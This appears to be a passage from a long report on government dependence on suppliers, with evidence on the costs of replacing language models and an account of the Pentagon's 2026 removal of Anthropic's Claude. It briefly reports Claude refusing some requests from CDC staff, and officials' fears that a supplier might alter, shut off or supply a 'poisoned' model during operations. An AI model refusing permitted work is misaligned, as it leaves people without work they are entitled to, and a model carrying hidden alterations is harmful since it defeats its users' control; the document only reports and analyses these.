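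Trump never said clearly what SpaceX could do to keep its contracts, so it is hard to say whether his threat to cancel them worked. Musk said on June 11 that he regretted some of his posts about the president. That may have been a response to the threat, but he also had investors to reassure and political reasons to make peace.

More than a year later, the government was still trying to reduce its dependence on SpaceX. In July 2026 the Space Force allowed two more companies to compete for national security launches (Novelly 2026, *Space Force adds two startups to military's growing list of national security*). In August officials gave three smaller contracts to other companies to hedge their bet on a SpaceX programme for aircraft-tracking satellites (Novelly 2026, *Officials hedge SpaceX aircraft-tracking satellite bet with three smaller company contracts*). The Pentagon has also made $150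 million loans to the rocket companies Stoke Space and Rocket Lab to expand their launch sites and factories (Werner 2026, *SpaceX's Rivals Are Already Filling The Void Left By Falcon 9*).

These alternatives were not ready when SpaceX decided to retire its Falcon 9 rocket in favour of the larger Starship, which many military satellites were not designed to fit. SpaceX turned down three military missions and no other company offered to fly them, according to *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (Boggioni, 2026), which summarises a Politico report. SpaceX had accounted for 85% of American launches in 2025. In 2026, booster problems grounded one rival's rocket, and another rival's exploded on its only Florida launchpad. A senior Space Force official played down the problem. SpaceX apparently acted for commercial reasons rather than in retaliation, but its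 refusal shows that a supplier can also withdraw from a customer that depends on it. *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms* (Novelly, 2026) reports that Congress may now look into how the military became so reliant on the company.

| | Boeing | BP | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Reform after holding a rival's documents | Proof of trustworthiness after the oil spill | None stated clearly |
| Substitute | Lockheed, with gaps on the West Coast and for GPS | Other fuel companies | Few for launches; no other American craft for astronauts |
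| Enforced | 20-month suspension; loss of ten launches | Ban on new contracts for over 15 months | Review only |
| Waived | Three sets of launch work | Some airport fuel | Not applicable |
| Ending | Agreement with outside monitoring | Five-year agreement with an auditor | SpaceX kept its main contracts |
| Supplier's conduct | New compliance measures | Further reforms; some came earlier | Musk softened his tone |

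### Whether waivers make a penalty empty

Amey argues that large contractors learn from waivers that they can misbehave and keep their government business. Boeing received three contracts worth more than $100 million while it was suspended. Amey also cites the telecom company MCI. The General Services Administration lifted MCI's suspension in January 2004, three days before a government long-distance contract was due to expire. He reports that even some officials who work on suspensions thought mergers in the defence industry had left the government with too few alternatives to be strict.

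But Boeing lost more than it kept. In 2003 analysts expected a coming competition for 15 to 20 launches to be worth about $1 billion, or $50 million to $67 million per launch. At those prices, the ten launches that went to Lockheed were worth $500 million to $670 million, several times the value Amey gives for the waived contracts. This is a rough estimate of revenue, not profit, and Boeing might not have won the last three launches anyway. The penalty also helped Lockheed gain a West Coast launch pad, which would make it a stronger competitor later.

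A waiver can make a threat more credible. Suppose an agency buys ten services from a company, each worth the same to the company. Replacing eight of them would cost the agency 20 each, and replacing the other two would cost 300 each, so excluding the company completely would cost 760. If the agency grants waivers for the two services that are expensive to replace, its cost falls to 160, and the company still loses 80% of the business. The agency may therefore be willing to impose the partial penalty even if it would never impose the full one.

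Suspending a supplier with waivers works less well if the company earns most of its profit from services nobody else can provide, because the waivers let it keep that work. It also gives companies a reason to make themselves hard to replace. The Air Force reduced this problem with Boeing by helping Lockheed provide one of the services that only Boeing could, so a future suspension would need fewer waivers.

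Three well-known cases can't show how often governments carry out such penalties, because they have the same selection problem as the data on sanctions. When Amey's group asked 12 agencies for records on their top contractors, only one said it had ever considered suspending or debarring any of those contractors. Officials may have been too timid, or they may have dealt with misconduct in other ways.

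The cases also cannot isolate the effect of dependence. Boeing and BP had committed serious misconduct, which gave officials a legal ground to act and made inaction embarrassing. SpaceX's only problem was that its owner had fallen out with the president, so its contracts might have survived even if the government had had several good alternatives. None of the three companies was resisting a new contract term, and a company may find it easier to apologise for past misconduct than to give up a limit it has publicly defended.

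## Measurements of what it costs to replace a language model

The Air Force could list the launches that only Boeing could fly, but the work of replacing a language model is harder to list because it ranges from changing the model's name in a program to changing its users' habits. Researchers have measured the software work in public code and commercial services. Most of the evidence on security approval and retraining staff consists of estimates from officials and contractors.

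### The model's name in code

A program usually requests a hosted model by name. When the supplier retires the model, those requests fail until someone enters a new name. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) uses such retirements to study how developers switch models. Kim searched GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, for changes from 2024 to September 2026 that mentioned retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Kim found 22,555 changes in 17,703 projects and matched 5,139 of the changes to an official retirement. Of those, 3,933 concerned models that the supplier had already shut down.

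Two coders independently read a sample of 300 matches and agreed that only 62% were genuine moves away from a retired model. The rest included routine updates to lists of models and moves to the model in question. These false matches were more common among changes made before a shutdown, so the raw data overstated how often developers switched in time. Kim corrected for this by weighting each group of changes by its genuine share. For example, if 45% of the early changes and 80% of the late ones were genuine, a raw late share of 72% would become 82%. Kim's actual correction used separate rates for each supplier and also raised the late share from 72% to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

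About four in five migrations came after the shutdown date, but not all of those applications had broken. The coders classed 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to a working service and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure. Roughly a third of all genuine migrations were therefore repairs after a shutdown. Some failures were easy to miss, such as that of a program for identifying dog breeds, which handled the error by answering "Golden Retriever" every time.

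Developers moved earlier when they had more notice. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before shutting down models, and 89% of the moves away from those models were late, meaning they came after the shutdown. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, and 13% of the moves away from it were late. Kim estimates that doubling the notice would reduce a late share of 80% to about 60%. But notice can't explain all of the variation, because four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice had raw late shares ranging from 59% to 97%. Leaving the Assistants API also required developers to rewrite code rather than just change a model name, which may have led them to plan ahead.

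These figures show when developers acted, not how long the work took. The Pentagon's 180-day phase-out was about as long as those four notice periods, but an agency under orders has more reason to start early than the owner of a hobby project.

Developers had written the model's name directly into their source code in 94% of migrations. Many migrations required few other changes, but applications with more software around the model needed much larger ones.

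| Type of application | Share of migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Document retrieval | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

The figure of 693 lines comes from only 62 migrations. Among the changes that the coders confirmed as genuine, prompt-only applications added a median of 7 lines, while the medians for the three more complex types ranged from 224 to 411. The gap between simple and complex applications is therefore more certain than the differences among the complex ones. Lines of code are also a poor measure of labour, especially now that AI tools write many of them, and at least 43% of the matched changes credited an AI coding assistant.

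Only 8% of the migrations that named a new model went to a different supplier, and another 16% added a second supplier alongside the first. Kim's line counts therefore mostly measure moves to a newer model from the same company. An exclusion designation would forbid those moves, and switching to a rival probably takes more work.

Some developers route their requests through a separate layer of software so they can change models in one place. Kim writes that such a layer makes the fix smaller, but the median fix added 20 lines with a layer and 8 without one, perhaps because larger applications are more likely to have one. Developers with a layer were also late 70% of the time, so a procurement rule requiring one would not ensure a prompt switch.

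### Prompts and output formats

Developers write prompts by trial and error, and a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a search product called Tursio that turns questions into database queries. Its prompts, written for GPT-4-32k, passed every test on that model, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. After the developers rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. Even a 2% failure rate can matter, because Tursio makes an average of 33 model calls for each question.

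Prompts tuned closely to one model give mixed results on others. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), moving such prompts between models improved accuracy on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairs and reduced it in 16. The prompt that helped its own model most made five of the seven other models worse. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average loss of 1.4% when 11 models used each other's tuned prompts on a reasoning test. Ordinary prompts may transfer better because nobody has fitted them so closely to one model's mistakes.

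Programs often read a model's answers, so an answer in the wrong format can cause an error even if its content is right. GPT-4.5-preview caused errors of this kind in Tursio. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports the same problem in a comparison of two more recent OpenAI models. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below it when the marking ignored small differences in format. A developer has to find such errors, but can then often fix them with clearer instructions or a more tolerant program.

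### Agents and their tools

An agent is a model that works through a task by running commands, editing files or using other programs. The software around the model, called a harness, gives it tools, returns error messages and controls when it stops. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. With the OpenHands harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of 63 hard command-line tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 31. With the PI harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38.

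A team that replaced Claude with GPT inside OpenHands would complete five fewer tasks, but if it also moved to PI it would complete two more. A trial that changes only the model can therefore exaggerate the loss to a team that also adapts its software. To adapt, the team would have to choose a new harness, connect it to its systems and learn to use it.

The two models differed by more in some harnesses than in others, partly because models make different mistakes and harnesses handle them differently. OpenHands, for example, stops a run after the same action fails repeatedly. In 48 of the 55 runs it stopped this way, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), the choice of harness changed the scores of nine models by only 5 to 9.5 points, so the 30-point gap between Claude and GPT in PI is probably an extreme case.

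Suppliers also make harnesses, and an agency barred from Anthropic would lose Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, along with the model. *EvoX* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra did best in OpenAI's Codex. Li and colleagues found no consistent advantage to using a model in its supplier's harness. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of three benchmarks, and Codex was never the best for GPT.

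### Document search and fine-tuned models

Many applications search a collection of documents and pass the relevant ones to the language model. To make this search possible, a separate embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the application stores these lists in an index. An agency that replaces only the language model can keep the index, but if it also replaces the embedding model, it must process every document again, because different embedding models produce numbers that aren't comparable.

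Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, tested ways to avoid reprocessing every document and found that they only postponed the work. One method translates new queries into the old model's numbers. In a typical upgrade, the best version of this method found 64% as many relevant documents as the new model did, while the old model found about 95% as many. A better method processes documents as users' searches bring them up. It came close to the new model's quality after processing 26% of the collection, but it still had to process the rest before the old index could be removed. For hundreds of millions of documents, processing all of them takes days of computing.

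Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour by training it further on examples. Developers often store the result as an adapter, a small set of numbers added to the original model. An adapter fits the layers of one particular model, as *Heirloom* (2026) explains, so it can't attach to a model with a different structure. Even an update to the same model can make the adapter less effective. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that retraining takes about four hours on one high-end chip for each adapter, or 8,000 hours for a company with 2,000 of them. A cluster of 100 chips could finish that in just over three days. The paper's method of reusing the old adapter makes retraining up to 8.9 times as fast, but it needs an updated version of the same model, which an excluded supplier could no longer provide.

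An agency can retrain a model only if it still has its training examples. If it kept the adapter but not the examples, collecting and labelling new ones could take far longer than the retraining itself.

### Testing a replacement

A new model can score higher on average and still do worse on some tasks. Xu and Wu put 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted a model as worse on a question only if its chance of answering correctly fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, yet GPT-5.5 did worse on 6% of the problems. Across all the upgrades and subjects, the newer model did worse on between 4% and 15% of the questions. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Xu and Wu almost never found a change when they randomly shuffled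 the answers between models.

An agency therefore has to test a replacement model on its own tasks. Few of the developers in Kim's data seem to have done this, since only 4.5% of the matched changes mentioned an evaluation or a set of tests.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful replacement at Verint, an American software company. One of Verint's services answers questions from customer-support staff, using documents supplied by a search system. The service handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions of the world. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was about to retire.

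Verint first limited its choice to the 11 models that had passed internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and availability. It then dropped two open models from OpenAI because they could not reliably produce answers in the XML format the service needs. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a similar problem until the team added examples to the prompt.

The next two steps compared correctness, speed and how often each model said it did not know the answer. Three people graded 146 answers by hand, and the team used their grades to estimate how often automatic grading was wrong. On Verint's own questions, the best automatic grader still approved an estimated 37.5% of wrong answers, so the team widened its margins of error. It rejected Amazon's Nova Micro and Nova Lite and Google's Gemma 3 because it could not be confident that they were better than Claude 3 Haiku. This was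 stricter than its stated rule of rejecting models that were measurably worse, and Nova Lite and Gemma 3 might have been good enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered more accurately but took about 50% to 80% longer.

In the fifth step, which checked style, the team dropped Qwen's slower reasoning mode because it broke the service's style rules more often, leaving five models. Verint chose Qwen3-32B without reasoning as its main replacement because it was cheap and available in every region. It chose Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work that involved files. Both models scored higher than Claude 3 Haiku on correctness and answered faster.

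The old prompt transferred well to Nova 2 Lite. The team tried rewriting it by hand, with an Amazon tool and with an automatic optimiser, but no rewrite was clearly better than the original on both sets of test questions. Verint therefore changed suppliers without much prompt work. But the service does one well-defined task, the tests were small and only in English, and the old model was weak by 2026 standards. The paper also measures quality rather than staff time, so it does not estimate what the migration cost.

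### Security approval

Verint's internal checks ruled out many models before anyone tested their answers. Approval for classified military networks serves the same purpose but takes much longer. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) reports two estimates that people familiar with the dispute over Claude gave in February 2026. The military might go three months or longer without an equally powerful tool on its classified networks, and fully replacing Claude could take a year or more. Staff would have to change how data reached the model, work out how to share data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the replacement behaved as the military expected.

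The delay also depended on which cloud each supplier used. A defence official told Defense One that Claude reached the classified networks first partly because it was the easiest model to run on Amazon's cloud, the largest part of the Pentagon's main cloud programme. Google's models ran on Google's own cloud, and OpenAI worked mainly with Microsoft.

The longest estimate came from Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, who said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, 2026). In March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products then in use for operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On May 1 the Pentagon signed agreements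 with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026). By September it expected to finish the move in October, about seven months after its removal order, so Saunders' range was probably too high for that case. His estimate may still be right for systems that get less attention from senior officials.

### Users' habits

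Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that she worried about the first months after a switch. People who have used a model for a long time learn which of its answers to double-check. With a new model, they may keep looking for the old model's mistakes and miss the new one's. The heaviest users have the most to relearn because they built the most elaborate ways of working around Claude.

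Some Pentagon staff were already doing work by hand that Claude used to do. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, an official said colleagues had gone back to searching large datasets in programs such as Excel. Developers faced losing agents they had built to sort through data. Some staff were deliberately slow to replace Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. Most of these people spoke anonymously and preferred Claude, so they may have overstated the difficulty, but their reluctance still slowed the government's removal of Claude.

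*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical analysis of this kind of learning, in which a customer gets better at adapting a supplier's model with practice, making it cheaper to stay than to leave. If the effect is strong enough, the supplier gains by charging a low price at first so that the customer builds up experience and stays. The analysis also implies that the supplier loses much of this hold if the customer can apply its experience to other models. An agency could therefore reduce its dependence by training staff to write good tests and check answers from any model, rather than teaching them the quirks of one.

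### Why a change takes both minutes and months

According to the subheading of the Scientific American article, swapping one model for another on a classified network "takes minutes". A source close to Palantir, which ran Claude inside the military's secure systems, told the magazine that replacing and installing models was simple. But The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its Maven software, which used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. In Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), a senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive.

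These statements describe different parts of replacing a model. Installing an approved model and changing a name in the code can take minutes, as Kim's median of six added lines suggests, so speeding up that step hardly shortens the whole process. Someone has to approve the new model first, and afterwards people have to repair the software around it, test the results and learn to use it.

In the worked example of an agency changing models, the state had to value enforcement at more than 800. If coding agents did all the one-off work for free, that threshold would fall only to 600, because the agency would still have to wait for the substitute and accept its lower quality. Getting the substitute approved before the dispute, which would shorten the transition from six months to one, would also lower the threshold to 600. AI can also speed up some testing and paperwork, but an official still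 has to accept the risk of running the new model on a secret network.

### What customers pay to stay

Market data give a rough idea of how these costs add up. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, October 2026), which covers that Chinese model and Kimi K3, lists what keeps customers with a supplier: saved conversations, tools set up for one model, access permissions, and links to other software. It cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models easily. From May to September 2025, closed models, which only their makers or approved partners can run, handled about 80% of the text there. At the average prices Taboga quotes, they cost about eight times as much as open models, even though the open models reached about 90% of their performance.

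Some of that premium paid for better answers and reliability, so it doesn't measure switching costs alone. The startup Lindy reportedly stopped paying it, moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories handled 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, down from 62% in January. Their traffic nearly tripled in that time, but total traffic grew almost eightfold, so most of the fall in share came from new use of other models. The figures don't show how many existing customers left.

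Taboga also notes that public administrations need audits, rules on where data is stored, and a supplier they can hold liable. Many of the cheap models on OpenRouter come from Chinese companies that a defence ministry would not accept, so Lindy had a much wider choice of replacements than the Pentagon.

### What the public evidence leaves out

No public dataset covers classified systems. Kim could see only public code in which a developer had named the retired model, so the study omits private systems and projects that never switched. The retirements Kim studied also cut off every user at once, whereas the military could keep running its deployed copies of Claude.

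Outside researchers also can't measure how a model performs on secret intelligence, or how much harm a mistake there would do. The military has reason to test much longer than Verint did for customer support, because a wrong answer in a targeting system could kill someone. Even the Pentagon was reportedly still asking its commands in February how much they used Claude.

### How progress changes the cost of leaving

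Rapid progress makes any particular model easier to replace. Verint could improve its service while changing suppliers because several companies had released better models than Claude 3 Haiku. Customers also have to replace their models regularly, about once a year in Verint's experience, so they would pay part of the switching cost anyway. If moving to the present supplier's next model would have accounted for 120 of the agency's 200 in one-off costs in the worked example, exclusion adds only 80, and the threshold falls from 800 to 680. However, regular replacement doesn't necessarily make customers better prepared. Among the 85 projects in Kim's data that went through more than one retirement, 73% of changes were late the first time, and the same share were late afterwards.

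An exclusion also bars the agency from every later model the supplier makes. If that supplier keeps improving faster than its rivals, the agency falls further behind each month. In the worked example, the substitute was always worth 10 a month less than the present model. If that gap instead grew by half a unit each month, the loss would total 675 over three years rather than 360, and the threshold would rise to 1,115.

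Which of these effects is larger depends on how long the supplier stays ahead and on which tasks. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, the top two models on one widely used index were Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so a buyer barred from Anthropic could still get one of them. In Li and colleagues' tests a few months later, an agency barred from Claude would have done worse on command-line tasks if it used OpenHands and much better if it used PI.

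## Observation of a removal: the Pentagon and Claude in 2026

The Pentagon had to bear these switching costs in 2026, while it was fighting Iran. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and it became the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. In February 2026 it was still the only one in use there. xAI had recently agreed to put its Grok model on classified systems, but Google's and OpenAI's models were available only on unclassified ones, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*.

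Palantir used Claude for its most sensitive military work, including the Maven Smart System, whose uses include planning strikes. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). With 40-hour weeks, that would cut 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar sells the system, and the saving comes from the whole system, not just Claude. Even a much smaller saving would make commanders reluctant to go without a model for a few weeks.

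Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without human input. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the Pentagon had regarded these limits as a security risk before the dispute. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

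The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model itself, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

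### The demand for all lawful uses

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. From December 4 to March 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon.

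Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He also argued that existing law was not written to address what AI can do with large amounts of data about Americans. A use could therefore be lawful and still amount to the mass surveillance that Anthropic wanted to prevent.

The Pentagon replied that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that its own policies restricted autonomous weapons, so it saw no need for a company to add written limits. It also said there were many grey areas and it could not argue over individual cases with a supplier. Michael later told the federal court for the Northern District of California that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic denies that it ever asked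 for a role in approving operations.

An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which also troubled officials. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use. To the officials, the question meant that a supplier might object in the middle of an operation, even if Anthropic had not.

If the military never intended to do either of the prohibited things, its main objection to the clause would have been the precedent. But the two sides also seem to have disagreed about actual uses. A source told Axios that the Pentagon's last offer would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, web-browsing and financial data bought from data brokers. Michael told CBS News (*Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*) that the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge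 the existing laws and policies in writing. Anthropic called that offer inadequate, saying the accompanying legal language let the military disregard the limits.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general rule and given other suppliers a reason to ask for their own. That month Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and on February 12 he discussed the subject with the New York Times. These public positions made it harder for either man to back down, as in Schelling's account of commitment.

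### Threats to exclude Claude and to commandeer it

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. The only detailed account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, and the government has not disputed it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said he would love to work with the company, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

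Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to supply goods and services for national defence. Anthropic would then have to provide Claude without the two restrictions.

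The justifications for these threats contradicted each other. Excluding Claude required the government to argue that Anthropic endangered national security, while commandeering it required arguing that the company was essential to national security. The Northern District of California later treated the threat to commandeer Claude as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

The Pentagon did not carry out its threat to compel supply. Doing so would have let the military keep Claude and gain the right to use it as it wished, without the cost of switching to another model. But a court might have found that the power to compel supply did not include the power to rewrite the terms of use, and an unwilling supplier could have put less effort into later versions. By mentioning the law, Hegseth also showed Anthropic how much the Pentagon wanted to keep Claude, which made it harder to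 believe that he would give it up.

Anthropic refused on February 26, a day before the deadline. In a public statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its contractors, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the demand. The threat of exclusion had failed to win the concession, and no one yet knew whether Hegseth would carry it out.

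Yielding might not have protected Anthropic, although the ultimatum implied that it would. The government argued in court that the company might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed, and the Northern District of California read this as an admission that signing on February 27 would not have been enough. But the government made that argument months later, when it had a designation to defend. In February, both sides were still negotiating as if a signature would settle the matter.

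Anthropic had some reason to think the Pentagon was bluffing. Claude had no approved rival on the classified networks, and one defence official admitted to Axios that removing it would be a "huge pain in the ass". Hegseth carried out the threat anyway. A supplier that considered only how hard Claude would be to replace would have wrongly expected him to back down, because he also cared about the precedent for other AI companies and, judging by his language, about answering a public challenge.

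### From social media posts to removal orders

President Trump announced the ban at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline had passed. Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour later. A source told Axios that Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal at the time. On March 4, a day after the date on the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

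One explanation is that officials were not coordinating, so a negotiator kept working on an agreement that his superiors had already given up on. Another is that officials imposed the ban partly to get better terms. The Northern District of California took a third view, that the government wanted to punish Anthropic publicly and would have quietly made a deal with it afterwards. The two sides did not reach an agreement.

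The orders differed in what they covered and when they took effect.

| Date in 2026 | Order | What it covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump's post | All federal agencies | Immediate, with six months for the Pentagon and similar users |
| February 27 | Hegseth's post | All commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic | Immediate for contractors; August 27 for the Pentagon's own use |
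| March 3 | Formal designations under Section 3252 and FASCSA | Certain Pentagon purchases and subcontracts | Immediate, with no date for finishing removal |
| March 5 or 6 | First removal memo | All Pentagon systems and defence industry contracts | 180 days, or about September 2 |
| April 2 | Second removal memo | Almost identical | 180 days, or September 29 |

Hegseth's post was by far the broadest of these orders for private companies, and the formal designation was narrower. When Amodei acknowledged the designation on March 5, he said it affected only uses of Claude that were directly part of Pentagon contracts. The D.C. Circuit noted that by April the Pentagon had still not extended it to contractors' other work. The ban on all dealings was therefore a public threat for about a week and never took effect.

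Michael gave the written reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2, after the announcement. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had used the negotiations for its own publicity and had become increasingly hostile in the press. The Pentagon announced on March 5 that the designation was "effective immediately" (Toropin, 2026), although a source told CBS that it contained no timetable for removing Claude.

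The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set the timetable. The court dates her first memo March 5, while CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates it March 6 and reports that senior leaders received it the following Monday. On April 2 she issued a second memo, which restarted the 180 days. Its wording was almost the same, but it no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", according to Breaking Defense (2026).

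The wording probably changed in response to the courts. A week earlier, the Northern District of California had temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation but left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers by lawful means. Without the accusation, Davies' order looked more like an ordinary decision about which software to use. The new start date also gave the department almost four more weeks.

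Even the 180-day limit had exceptions. Davies' first memo allowed use to continue "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). A unit had to show that the work was critical and directly supported national security operations, show that no viable alternative existed, and submit a plan to reduce the risk. The Air Force had used waivers similarly when it suspended Boeing, to keep the few services it could not yet replace.

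### Use in operations against Iran

American strikes on Iran began the weekend after the ban. Two sources told CBS that the military used Claude in the strikes, though it was not clear how. Later that month, Reuters' sources said the military was still using it in the conflict. One expert Reuters quoted called this "the clearest signal" of how highly the Pentagon valued the tool.

Anthropic argued in its brief that its product could not be an immediate danger if the military insisted on using it in critical systems for six more months. The argument is strongest against the Pentagon's claim of urgency, which was its reason for designating the company without hearing from it first. Giving Anthropic a few weeks to reply would have added little to the risk of using the product for six months.

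The military's continued use of Claude is a weaker argument against removing it at all, and how strong that argument is depends on what the Pentagon feared. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. If officials had believed that, using the model in combat would have been reckless. A week later he wrote only about the risk in updates, and the government went on to argue that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. That fear is consistent with continued use, since the military could keep running a copy it had already tested and refuse to install a new one.

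The fighting made removing Claude riskier, because an interruption to strike planning matters far more in a war. It also gave the Pentagon more reason to want a supplier that would not dispute how the military used its product. In April the D.C. Circuit cited the conflict when it refused to suspend the exclusion, because it did not want to make the military keep dealing with an unwanted vendor.

### Delay and compliance inside the Pentagon

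According to Reuters, the staff who put off replacing Claude were still building automated workflows with it. Each week of delay therefore let them get more use from the tool but left more to rebuild later. Others prepared to go back to it if the dispute ended. Contractors faced a similar choice between moving quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that would let them return quickly.

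Waiting was a reasonable bet for each office, because an office that had done nothing would avoid all the work and expense of removing Claude if the two sides settled before the deadline. But if many offices waited and no settlement came, the department as a whole would be late. Senior officials could reduce the temptation to wait by making a settlement look unlikely. Michael's friendly emails in early March would have increased it if staff had known about them.

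But one official, who thought the change wasteful, told Reuters that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Some parts of the military committed early to the removal. On March 20 Colonel Arlon Smith told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). He was describing policy, so his statement does not show that no Marines were using it that day.

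The Pentagon ordered its contractors, including the largest defence firms, to assess and report how far they relied on Anthropic's products and to begin phasing them out. Trade associations for government contractors told the federal court for the Northern District of California that firms had lost contracts, frozen partnerships and lacked clear guidance about products that Claude had helped to write. The associations supported Anthropic in the case, but the Justice Department's later clarifications suggest that the early instructions were unclear.

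Some of the effects reached companies that did no military work. One of Anthropic's partners, which had been paying it millions of dollars a year, switched to another company's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

The move to substitutes started slowly. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the department was working to install several other models. Agreements with seven AI companies on May 1 allowed it to use more models on classified networks. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By then, more than half of the original six months had passed.

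### Cut-offs and new uses at other agencies

Civilian agencies moved much faster. State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The day after the president's post, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise Claude. The Treasury removed Anthropic's models from its systems within a week, and the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to block access with firewalls. These agencies had probably used Claude mainly as a separate tool, which an administrator can switch off without rebuilding anything else.

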